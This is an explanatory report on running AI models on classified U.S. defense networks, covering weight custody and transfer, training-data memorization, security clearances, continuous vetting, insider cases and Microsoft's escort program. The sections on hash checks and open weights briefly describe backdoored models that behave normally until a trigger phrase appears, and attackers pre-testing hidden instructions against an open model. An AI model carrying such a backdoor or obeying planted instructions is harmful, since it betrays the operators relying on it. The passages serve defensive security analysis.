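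On that description, the Pentagon can use the model without its own copy of the weights, and OpenAI decides which model and which filters run. The cloud provider's staff would ordinarily administer the servers, but OpenAI did not name the provider or say whether the provider's technicians can read the weights.

Control over the filters matters because the Pentagon and OpenAI may want different things from them. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a custom version with "minimal refusal rates," according to documents obtained by The Intercept (2026). OpenAI says it provides no model with its "guardrails off" and keeps full discretion over the safety stack. The request and OpenAI's position are compatible, since a model can refuse less often and still refuse some things. But if the Pentagon ran the filters on its own machines, it could settle any disagreement without asking OpenAI.

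Military users worked with Claude on classified systems through software made by another company, Palantir. That software determined what they could ask Claude to do and which data it received. Under such an arrangement, the developer may not deal directly with the people who use its model.

### Weights on a government machine

A developer can instead install its model's weights on a computer the government owns. The clearest public case is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory does nuclear weapons research for the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's impact levels don't apply there.

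OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer, for researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network in 2025 and was running OpenAI's o3 on it by August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, which combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI. Its classified work includes studying how plutonium ages. The director of Los Alamos called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computing resource of this kind.

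At Los Alamos, a copy of o3's weights is on a government machine, Venado. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The people who administer Venado therefore answer to Triad and the government, and OpenAI depends on them to keep the weights safe. Los Alamos did not explain in its announcement how the weights reached the machine, whether OpenAI had encrypted them, or what would happen to the old copy when a newer model replaced o3. Those details would show how much control OpenAI kept.

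This arrangement suits a laboratory that already has a very large computer and the staff to run it, but few military offices have either. The arrangement also makes it harder for the developer to run its own filters, because the machine's administrators must cooperate on every change to them.

### An air-gapped appliance

An air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Some companies sell a whole air-gapped cloud, with the hardware and software already put together, which a customer can install in its own building.

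Google's version, Google Distributed Cloud, received authorization in 2024 for Top Secret Defense Department missions and for Secret and Top Secret intelligence agency missions, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. Both the cloud and a smaller air-gapped appliance received Level 6 authorization in May 2025, as Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced. The product could hold some Top Secret defense data before it had DISA's approval for Secret data because the approvals come from separate processes.

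Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists the parts that the level 6 authorization covers. They include Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, and tools for managing accounts, storing encryption keys, keeping audit logs and detecting intruders. An air-gapped cloud needs such tools on site, while a connected one can run them from the provider's data centers. The list names model families without version numbers, so a buyer can't tell how recent the approved Gemini is. It also doesn't establish that Gemini runs on the smaller appliance.

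Google keeps the original weights, and the customer's site holds a working copy. According to MeriTalk, Google has said that agencies can "host" and "control" the system, so an agency can choose the building and the people who administer the machines.

Authorization alone did not put Gemini into use. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* reported that in 2026, a year after the level 6 approval, Google and the Pentagon were still negotiating the use of Gemini in classified settings. The talks covered additional racks of AI chips, including the first of Google's own chips in an accredited classified environment. Without enough chips, an approved cloud can be too slow to serve a large model to thousands of users.

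### Moving the weights in

All three arrangements require someone to move a very large file from an unclassified network to a classified one. No public Pentagon document appears to give a procedure specifically for model weights. The steps described here follow common practice for bringing software onto classified networks, and sites differ in the details.

The process starts with approval. The team that wants the model identifies the exact version, its source, its purpose and the machine that will run it. The authorizing official reviews the evidence from the Assess Only process and decides whether the system can accept the model. If the weights are proprietary, the developer also has to agree to the new copy, and the contract should specify who may open it and when the site must delete it.

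Next the developer prepares the package. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, split into several hundred files. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The developer lists all the fingerprints in a document called a manifest and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

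Staff then scan the package on the unclassified side. Ordinary malware scanners look for harmful code in the package, which includes the software that serves the model and the scripts that load it. Weights can also be dangerous in some formats. Python's pickle format, which many older models use, can run commands when a program opens the file. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and simple descriptions of them. Many scanners skip very large files by default, so staff may need to change the settings.

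A site can bring the encrypted package onto the classified network on physical media or over a one-way link. With physical media, an authorized person copies the package to a drive, carries it in and records each handover. Security staff normally treat a drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified machine, so they don't send it back out for the next delivery. The site has to store or destroy the drive, which holds another copy of the weights until it is destroyed.

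A one-way link usually relies on a data diode. In a typical design, an optical fiber has a transmitter on the unclassified side and only a receiver on the classified side, so data has no physical path back. Because the receiver can't report missing data, the sender either includes extra data for rebuilding lost pieces or sends everything more than once. At one gigabit per second, sending two terabytes once takes about four and a half hours.

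The diode also helps the developer, because an intruder on the classified side can't use that link to send the model weights out. Someone could still take the weights out of the building in other ways, such as on a portable drive.

On the classified side, staff recalculate the fingerprints, compare them with the manifest and check the signature. They should have received the public key separately, because an attacker who replaced the whole package could also replace a key sent inside it. They then load the model and give it a set of test questions. The wording of its answers may differ from the originals because different chips round numbers slightly differently, but a large drop in accuracy suggests a faulty installation.

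Finally, the site registers the model and deletes the temporary copies made during the transfer. The record should include the version, fingerprints, approval, location of every copy and the person responsible for it. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, the site can use this record to find every machine that needs the new version.

Every update, including updates to the filters around the model, goes through much of this process again. By promising to keep updating its classifiers, OpenAI is also committing to regularly bring new software into a classified network.

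### What a matching hash proves

If the fingerprints match, the files that arrived are almost certainly identical to the files the developer hashed. An attacker would need about 2^256 attempts to make a different file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint by trial and error, and nobody has publicly shown a practical shortcut. A valid signature shows that someone with the developer's private key approved the manifest. Together, these checks protect well against damaged drives and tampering in transit.

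Hash checks provide no evidence that the model was sound to begin with. If an intruder altered the weights at the developer's offices before anyone calculated the hash, the altered files will pass. So will a model with a backdoor, trained to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase. A malware scanner won't find the backdoor, because it consists of ordinary numbers among billions of others. Testing may find it, but only if the testers happen to try an input close enough to the trigger.

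Hashing also does not protect against theft. A dishonest courier could copy the drive overnight, and every check the next morning would still succeed, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. Encryption prevents such theft as long as the key travels separately. For the developer, encryption in transit matters at least as much as the hash.

Changes made after the model arrives can also invalidate the check. Engineers often convert weights to a more compact number format so that a model fits on the available chips. The conversion changes every fingerprint, so the site needs a new manifest and a record of how it made the new files from the old ones. The server also has to repeat the check each time it loads the model, because someone could have replaced a file since the last check.

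### Why tuned weights stay where they are

Moving a document from a Secret network to an unclassified one is slow but possible. A trained reviewer reads it, removes what is classified and approves the rest. A reviewer cannot do this with a model's weights, because a secret the model has learned may be spread across billions of numbers that mean nothing individually.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that they could recover hundreds of passages of training data word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2 just by prompting it. The passages included names and phone numbers, and some had appeared in only one training document. Later work by Carlini and others found that larger models memorize more, and that models are more likely to memorize text they see repeatedly. Tuning a model on a small collection of reports usually means showing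 it the same reports several times, which makes it more likely to memorize them.

Executive Order 13526 gives a policy basis for caution, though it was written in 2009 without language models in mind. It defines information as knowledge or documentary material "regardless of its physical form or characteristics," and requires people who put classified information into a new form to carry over the original markings. On a cautious reading, these rules cover tuning, so a model tuned on Secret reports would be Secret, and one tuned on a mixture of Secret and Top Secret reports would be Top Secret.

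The order doesn't settle whether weights count as classified if nobody can extract a secret from them, or how much testing is enough to conclude that nobody can. Testers can show that a model is unsafe to release by finding a leak, but they may miss one by asking the wrong questions. It is also unclear how far the rule reaches. A cleared user who marks an answer about a Secret report as "good" or "bad" reveals very little, but a model tuned on a hundred thousand such ratings may learn which conclusions the analysts favor.

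Differential privacy, a mathematical technique, might eventually make some tuned models releasable. It adds random noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the result. Take two collections of training records, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the trainer chooses. When both are close to zero, an outsider who studies the finished weights can hardly tell whether a given record was in the training data. This works well for medical data, where each patient may be one record. Military secrets fit it badly. If two hundred reports mention the same weakness in a radar, the method can hide each report and still teach the model about the weakness. More noise would give more protection, but it would also make the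 tuned model less useful.

Agencies can avoid much of the problem by not tuning the weights. An assistant that searches classified files, like the Army maintenance office's, can use an unmodified model, so the weights retain nothing from those files. If an agency needs to tune the model, it can train an adapter, a small set of additional numbers that works alongside the original weights. The classified material then affects only the adapter, which the site can store and delete separately. The copy of the developer's weights on the classified machine would still not normally leave.

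All this limits what a developer can learn from classified work. The developer can't study the tuned model at its own offices or use it to improve its commercial product. A cleared employee may be able to report that the model handles long tables badly, if a reviewer agrees that the description is unclassified.

### Custody of open and closed weights

Custody is a different problem for open-weight models, because a thief gains nothing by stealing weights that the developer has published for anyone to download. A site can make as many copies as the license allows and install them without the developer's staff. It can also keep a tested version for as long as it likes, whatever the developer does later. Michael described open source as a new effort for the Pentagon and one of its "multiple different paths" to supply.

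The developer of a closed model has reason to limit the number of copies, encrypt them, inspect the site and require deletion when the contract ends. These conditions give it some influence over how the government uses the model. OpenAI is confident that its technology will not direct autonomous weapons partly because it runs the filters itself and keeps the model off edge devices. The developer of an open-weight model can put similar limits in its license, but it has no technical means of enforcing them on a network it can't see. This suits a department that wants to use its software for every lawful purpose, but it is a drawback if the developer's limits are a useful safeguard.

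Open weights need the same checks for tampering as closed ones, and possibly more care about their source, because anybody can upload a modified copy of a popular model under a similar name. The site should get the fingerprints from the developer. If the developer has not signed the files, staff have weaker evidence of where they came from. An attacker who expects the Pentagon to use a particular open model can also download it in advance and test hidden instructions until they find one that it reliably follows.

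Once an agency tunes an open-weight model on Secret reports, most of these differences disappear. Anyone can still download the original file, but the tuned version needs the same protection as the reports.

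## How a security clearance is granted, checked and kept current

The people who install, run and repair a model on a classified network need the government's permission as well as the developer's trust. If an AI company offers an engineer a job keeping its model running on a Top Secret network, she can't apply for a clearance herself. The company has to request it, and can do so only if it has classified work for her and a clearance of its own.

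### The company's clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may take part in classified work. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which can't apply for itself. For an AI developer, the sponsor might be the Pentagon office that wants the model or the cloud provider that will host it. Sponsorship can begin during the bidding if the company needs classified information to take part, so some companies can avoid the circular problem that new cloud providers face at level 6.

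The company must be organized under U.S. law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. Three of its officials need clearances: the senior manager, the facility security officer who runs its security program, and the official responsible for detecting insider threats. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles these cases for the Pentagon, also examines whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence.

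A company with a foreign investor can still be cleared. If the investor is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company, the eCFR allows an agreement that puts at least one cleared U.S. citizen on the board as an outside director. If the investor does control the company, the terms are stricter, and Top Secret work generally requires a separate finding that the access serves the national interest. DCSA's strategic plan sets a goal of vetting companies within 14 days of receiving a complete package in 90% of cases, but negotiating an agreement over foreign ownership takes additional time.

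A company with a facility clearance needs a separate approval to keep classified material at its own offices. An AI developer whose engineers do all their classified work in a government building may never need that approval.

### The application and the investigation

The company may request clearances only for the employees its contract requires. The eCFR forbids requests meant to build up "a cache of cleared employees," so the company can't request clearances for its whole engineering department in case it gets more classified work later. The company can start the clearance process before the engineer's first day if it has made her a written job offer and she has accepted in writing. She must then begin work within 45 days of becoming eligible.

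She also has to prove her citizenship. The government can give a non-citizen a limited access authorization if they have rare skills urgently needed for a contract and no suitable citizen is readily available. But this authorization never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. At an AI company with many non-citizen researchers, the person who understands the model best may therefore be unable to work on it once it runs on a classified system.

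The engineer fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire about where she has lived and worked, her relatives and contacts abroad, her finances, any drug use and any arrests. Her company's security officer checks that the form is complete but may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. The company also submits her fingerprints. Investigators rejected 2.9% of submissions in the spring of 2026, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming federal vetting.

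Investigators then collect the facts. A Tier 3 investigation, which supports a Secret clearance, is mostly record checks, with interviews if something needs explaining. A Tier 5 investigation, which this engineer needs, supports Top Secret and normally includes interviews with her and people who know her. DCSA conducts about 95% of the federal government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

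The government is replacing its five numbered tiers with three, called Low, Moderate and High. Moderate will support Secret clearances and High will support Top Secret. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to conduct investigations under the new standards, and the others have until the end of September 2027. Security officers will see both the old and new labels in people's records for years.

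DCSA is also trying out AI in its own investigations. An official described using it for "little tiny decisions" that the agency then brings to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The headline's "months to hours" can't describe the whole process, which still takes most of a year for a typical contractor.

### Adjudication

An adjudicator, a trained government official, reads the investigators' findings and decides whether the engineer is an acceptable risk. The adjudicator applies the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. Its 13 guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct, past handling of protected information and misuse of computers. The adjudicator weighs favorable and unfavorable facts together, which SEAD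 4 calls the "whole-person concept," and resolves any remaining doubt against the engineer.

If the engineer's brother lives in a country known to recruit American sources, and she still owes money from a failed startup, neither fact settles the case. The adjudicator asks how close she is to her brother, whether anyone could use him to put pressure on her, how the debt arose and whether she is paying it off. If she deliberately left either fact off her form, the omission could hurt her more than the fact itself, because the process depends on applicants telling the truth. Seeing a counselor about the stress can't by itself count against her.

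The adjudicator can approve an applicant, refuse her, or approve her with a warning or conditions. SEAD 4 says "there is no positive test for allegiance," only negative indicators. A favorable decision therefore means that the adjudicator could explain or manage any serious warning signs the investigators found.

A contractor's applicant may not have to wait for the final decision. DCSA routinely considers these applicants for interim eligibility at the start of the investigation, according to its *Interim Clearances*. It can grant interim eligibility only if nothing adverse has turned up, and normally for no more than a year. It can also withdraw it without giving the applicant a right to appeal. For compartmented intelligence, the agency that controls the compartment decides whether an interim decision is enough.

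### From eligibility to a first login

People use "clearance" loosely to mean an investigation, eligibility or access. The investigation collects facts about the engineer, and eligibility is the government's judgment based on those facts. Access is permission to see particular information, and DCSA doesn't grant it by finding her eligible.

A contractor's employee must first sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government in front of a witness, who dates it the same day. If she refuses, her company must deny her access and report the refusal. Someone responsible for the information then has to confirm her need to know. To fix a crashed model server, for example, she may need administrator rights on that server but not access to the reports that analysts feed into it. If her work touches compartmented intelligence, the agency in charge must separately approve her access to it and brief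 her on the rules. The system's owner should create her account only after these steps are complete.

The Pentagon counts eligible people who have access separately from eligible people who don't. If the engineer moves to an unclassified project, her company ends her access, but she can remain eligible. The company can restore her access later without a new investigation, provided her last one is still sufficient and nothing adverse has come up. While she has no access, the company must still report any adverse information about her.

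### How long it takes

Contractors wait an average of more than six months for a Secret clearance and about eight months for Top Secret, according to DCSA's latest figures, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site and news outlet for cleared workers.

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
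| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

If the company started the engineer's case on January 1, investigators would finish around April 28, and an adjudicator would decide around September 1. More than half of her wait would come after the investigation, so hiring more investigators would do little to shorten the longest part of the delay.

Older figures look better partly because officials used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. On that measure, contractors waited 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Comparing those figures with the new ones doesn't show how much the process has slowed, if at all. In the Performance Accountability Council's figures for all federal work in the spring of 2026, a high-risk investigation, the kind behind a Top Secret clearance,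 took 67 days on the old measure and 82 on the new one.

DCSA's backlog of initial investigations fell from a peak of 725,000 in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026). It has since grown again, and the Performance Accountability Council published two different figures for the spring quarter. Its main report gives 121,000, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000. Both reports attribute the growth to more requests for new clearances and more follow-up work on people who already have them.

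GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete. Of the figures on processing time, 86% were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20%. Much of what officials told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances took. Agency officials say they have since corrected the main calculation. The new averages for contractors are probably more accurate than the old ones, but a difference of a few days between two quarters is weak evidence of a real change.

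### Checking someone else's clearance

When the engineer arrives at the data center, a security officer looks her up in the government's system of record, because she can't prove her clearance by showing a card. For the Pentagon, that system is the Defense Information System for Security (DISS). Its Joint Verification System lets security staff confirm eligibility and document access, according to DCSA's *Defense Information System for Security (DISS)*. Other parts handle adjudication and appeals.

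A person's clearance record typically shows the level of eligibility, the date and type of the last investigation, any conditions on the approval, and the organization that currently sponsors the person's access. Intelligence agencies keep their decisions in a separate database, Scattered Castles, so an officer responsible for a compartmented system may have to check there too. Neither database can establish that the person has a need to know, so an officer who has confirmed Top Secret eligibility must still find out from someone what the person is there to do.

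A clearance alone doesn't entitle an employee to enter a host's site. For a short visit, her company usually sends a request through the Defense Information System for Security (DISS) with her name, the dates and the purpose. The host checks her identity and record, and decides what she may see.

A permanent move to another agency should be nearly as simple. The new agency is supposed to accept an existing decision at the same or a higher level unless significant adverse information has emerged. Transfers within the Defense Department take up to two days, according to the council. The process is less reliable between departments. GAO has recommended that the Director of National Intelligence address the concerns that lead some agencies to mistrust others' clearance processes. An agency may also require a polygraph test that the engineer's previous agency didn't.

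The Pentagon planned to replace DISS with the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which was due to be fully working in 2019. GAO found in 2025 that, after missing several deadlines, the Pentagon paused the program in 2024 and gave up on building an entirely new system. It now plans to modernize the old systems and finish the main development by the end of September 2027. Under this plan, DCSA moved DISS to the cloud (DCSA, 2025). The agency also expected to close the remaining gaps in a single repository for unclassified vetting records by September 2026, then spend the rest of the year fixing any problems.

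Even a modern database goes out of date when changes aren't entered promptly. The Pentagon's count of eligible people includes some who have left but whose eligibility hasn't run out. If the engineer resigns on a Friday and her company doesn't update DISS until the following Wednesday, an officer who looks her up on Monday will see her listed as a current employee. A sensible officer also calls her company before giving her control of a server.

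### Continuous vetting

For decades the government reinvestigated people with clearances on a schedule, typically every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Someone who ran up large debts a year after passing an investigation could keep a clearance for years before the government checked again. DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting.

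Computers compare each person's details with criminal, terrorism, financial, credit and foreign travel records, and with public records such as court filings. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, these checks can run at any time during a person's eligibility. One of the newer sources is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps fingerprints on file and reports changes to a person's criminal record. In February, DCSA extended it from a pilot group to contractors more widely (DCSA, 2026). People in the system must also update their questionnaires every five years.

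Everyone in the national security workforce is now supposed to be under continuous vetting, and about 984,000 of the enrollments belong to contractors. Coverage is lower in nonsensitive public trust jobs, where misconduct could damage public trust in the government but not national security. By the spring of 2026, 54% of the people in these jobs were enrolled, up from 27% three quarters earlier. The council rated the government's progress in managing vetting risks as "poor," largely because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

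An alert doesn't automatically end a person's access. DCSA first checks that it concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. Investigators then gather facts, and adjudicators decide whether to leave the clearance in place, work with the person on the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. If DCSA suspends or revokes it, the company must deny the person access immediately, though closing all of the person's accounts and sessions is a separate task.

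Continuous vetting can flag a problem years before a scheduled reinvestigation would. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) described an alert about an employee's fugitive warrant for attempted murder and assault, which came five and a half years before that person's next reinvestigation. Another alert came three days after DCSA enrolled an employee who was under investigation for ties to a terrorist organization. Officials chose these examples to promote the program, so they don't show how often it catches such cases.

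The harder part now is dealing with the alerts. The number of alert cases awaiting investigation tripled in one quarter of 2026, from about 9,000 to 27,000. Contractors complain that DCSA gives them no timeline for resolving an alert. An open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract while she keeps working on the old one. This makes little sense, because a serious alert should probably keep her off both contracts, and a mistaken one shouldn't stop her from moving. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that DCSA is gathering more data on how it handles alerts. Contractors also suggested involving the company's security officer sooner, since that person usually knows where the employee is and how to reach her.

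### Why rare insiders are hard to find

Better data would not remove a problem of arithmetic. Imagine 100,000 people with clearances, ten of whom intend to steal secrets. A vetting check flags 90% of the thieves and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and they are generous to the check. It finds nine of the thieves and misses one. It also flags 2% of the 99,990 innocent people, or about 2,000. The chance that a flagged person is a thief is

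9 / (9 + 2,000) ≈ 0.0045

or about one in 220. If it takes five hours to look into each flag, the whole list takes about 10,000 hours, which is five investigators working for a year.

Catching the tenth thief would barely change this ratio. There are many false alarms because the innocent group is so large, so only a lower error rate among innocent people helps much. For half the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000. A second check of the same quality, applied to everyone the first one flagged, would leave about eight thieves and 40 innocent people, which is a list investigators could work through. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two checks that both rely on credit reports will tend to flag the same indebted, honest people.

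The invented check also has the advantage of screening directly for thieves, whereas the real one, continuous vetting, mostly screens for arrests, debts and undisclosed foreign ties. These may make betrayal more likely, but most people with debts never sell secrets, and some people who betray their country have no credit problems.

Vetting is still useful, but a flag is a reason to ask questions and very weak evidence of guilt, and the absence of a flag doesn't prove much either. An organization that relies on vetting alone has to expect that someone it trusts will eventually misuse that trust, and the damage that person can do depends on how much they can access.

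### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both had Top Secret clearances and maintained computer systems. Official reviews found that both men could access far more classified information than their work required.

Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii when he copied a huge number of classified files and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in a 2016 review that he took about 1.5 million documents, used his privileges as a system administrator to search his coworkers' network drives, and obtained some of their credentials by misleading them. Snowden denies tricking anyone out of a password, and journalists who worked on the story have disputed other parts of the review. But hardly anyone disputes that an administrator's account let him collect material unrelated to his duties.

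The NSA promised to reduce its number of privileged users. When the Defense Department's inspector general checked in 2016, the agency couldn't show that it had. Officials no longer had the spreadsheet in which they had recorded the original number.

Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained networks at a Massachusetts Air National Guard base. He posted classified documents in an online chat group, pleaded guilty, and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. The Air Force inspector general reported in 2023 that members of his unit knew of as many as four occasions when he had looked at intelligence he didn't need, including one when he had written some of it down. Supervisors told him to stop, but some kept the full story from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general judged that reporting him properly would probably have ended the leaks several months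 earlier.

The unit also gave its computer staff intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general found that the briefings included more highly classified material than that purpose required, and made it harder for anyone to question what Teixeira was reading.

A more thorough background investigation might have raised doubts about either man. But Teixeira's colleagues had better evidence than any database because they saw his conduct firsthand. An engineer who maintains a classified AI system is in a similar position to both men because she needs broad technical control to do her job.

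### Deterrence and grounds for removal

Defenders of vetting can fairly reply that the false-alarm calculation counts only the thieves a check catches and leaves out two other benefits. One is deterrence. Someone with a hidden relationship with a foreign intelligence service may decide not to apply for a job that requires fingerprints, interviews and a form on which lying is a crime. Someone who already has a clearance may pay off a debt or report a foreign contact because she expects the government to find out.

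Nobody has a good count of the people who never applied, so the size of this effect is unknown. If it is large, the ten thieves in the example might have been 40 without vetting. Deterrence also makes an even smaller share of flags correct, because it leaves fewer thieves among the same number of innocent people, so a program that deters well can look wasteful.

Vetting also lets the government act without having to prove espionage to a jury, as a prosecutor would. An adjudicator can revoke a clearance over a deliberate lie on a form or a pattern of mishandling documents, and has to resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Officials therefore didn't need to wait for a leak before acting on the employee with the fugitive warrant.

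Grounds for removing someone from a sensitive position have no effect unless officials act on them. In September 2026 an inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security rejected the suggestion that they had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting. Although this dispute concerns a civilian agency, a defense contractor's security officer faces the same difficulty in acting on an unresolved alert, because the employee may be the only person who can keep the system running.

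## Which cloud and AI company staff must be vetted

DISA sets personnel rules for each impact level, and they apply to anyone at the cloud provider who has access to the system, even if their job has nothing to do with the data. Most staff who run a commercial cloud replace disks, install patches and answer support tickets, often for thousands of customers at once, and have no reason to read a customer's files. The rules still cover them because an administrator who can repair a storage system can often copy what is on it.

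### The rules in January 2025

DISA's January 2025 guide required providers to check workers' nationality and background. At level 2, workers could be of any nationality. At levels 4 and 5, they had to be U.S. citizens, U.S. nationals (such as people born in American Samoa) or other "U.S. persons," mostly green card holders. At level 6, they had to be U.S. citizens.

The background check also depended on the impact level. Tier 1 is the basic federal investigation, Tiers 2 and 4 are for positions of public trust, and Tiers 3 and 5 are for national security positions, so a higher number doesn't always mean a stricter version of the same check. DISA required Tier 1 at level 2 and Tier 2 at level 4. Level 5 required Tier 4 for staff who could reach customers' data and Tier 2 for those who couldn't. Level 6 required Tier 3 and a Secret clearance, or Tier 5 if the person's misconduct could do damage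 across the government or worldwide.

Some level 6 rules had little to do with a person's duties. The provider needed at least five people with Tier 5 investigations to hold senior meetings with the government. If a shared building required Tier 5 for unescorted access, the provider's staff there needed it too.

DISA accepted a lower-tier investigation for administrators who worked under supervision and had only temporary or narrowly limited rights. Such an administrator could have a Tier 2 investigation at level 5 if the supervisor had a Tier 4, or a Tier 3 at level 6 if the supervisor had a Tier 5. This follows a general federal policy that a job is less risky when someone in a more trusted position reviews the technical work. The arrangement depends on the reviewer understanding that work.

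DISA did not require commercial providers at levels 2 to 5 to meet the Pentagon's standards for training and certifying cybersecurity staff. It judged that changing how a company with many other customers hires and trains people would be too complicated. The mission owner could ask for more than the minimum, and had to write the investigations, any clearances and funding for them into the contract.

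### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems were at impact levels 4 and 5, where the Pentagon barred foreign persons from access, so Microsoft put an American with a security clearance, known as a digital escort, between the engineer and the system.

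An engineer in China filed a ticket, and an escort in the United States picked it up and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff every month. In January 2025 it advertised the escort position at $18 an hour and up. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but specific technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have."

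The escort arrangement dated from the mid-2010s, when Microsoft wanted federal cloud business but relied on engineers in China, India and Europe. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had raised the idea of hiring U.S. citizens to maintain its cloud. He considered that too expensive, and escorts became "the path of least resistance."

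Whether this broke the Pentagon's rule depends on what "access" means. DISA told ProPublica that escorted experts had no "direct, hands-on access" and only advised the authorized administrators who did the work. Under that definition, the rule didn't apply to the engineers because their escorts entered the commands. But the engineers chose those commands, and the escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did.

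Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea." A script can run to hundreds of lines and can download further programs once it starts. An escort who can't read it must rely on its name and the engineer's description, and a dishonest engineer can falsify both. A Secret clearance doesn't solve this problem, because it is a judgment about the escort's honesty, not their ability to read code.

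Escorting still had some value. Erickson said its main purpose was to stop engineers from seeing passwords or customers' data, and that it provided "a recording and a witness." An escort could also end a session that looked wrong. These measures protect reasonably well against snooping and carelessness, but they mostly help with deliberate sabotage only after it has happened. An Insight Global escort was sure that someone would catch a harmful update, but had "no idea" whether they would catch it before it did damage.

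Guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal technical standards, already called for the escorts of uncleared or foreign maintenance workers to be both fully cleared and technically qualified. Those guidelines were about visitors to a restricted office. Microsoft's contractors who did the escorting in the cloud were cleared, but according to the escort they often lacked the technical expertise.

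Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that escorts received specific training. It also cited automated code reviews and Lockbox, an internal review in which a US-based employee checked whether a request was safe. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the model, called the remaining risk "minimal." These controls may well have caught things an escort missed, but Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox worked, so its value is hard to judge. ProPublica did not identify any attack by an escorted engineer and noted that one would be hard to discover.

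Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained the security plan Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon, which didn't mention operations in China or foreign engineers. Senior officials said they hadn't known about the arrangement. But Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had complained about it in 2024, a year before the story came out. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three others, then closed the case and referred the matter to management.

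### What the Pentagon and Congress changed

Microsoft promised within days to stop using China-based engineers on Pentagon clouds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems. He then sent the company a "letter of concern" over a "breach of trust," ProPublica reported. He also opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security and ordered an outside audit of the escort program. The Pentagon did not respond in December when ProPublica asked how the two inquiries were going.

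The Pentagon's first rule change, in September 2025, was milder than Hegseth's post. According to ProPublica, it limited the work to "personnel from non-adversarial countries," so engineers in many foreign countries could continue under escort. Escorts now had to be technically qualified in the code or system involved. Providers also had to log each escort, each escorted engineer and their country of origin, along with the commands run and the settings changed.

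That revision closed the skills gap in theory, but it also removed much of the reason for escorting. Someone who can judge a storage engineer's commands as they arrive could usually do the engineer's job, so a company gains little by paying both.

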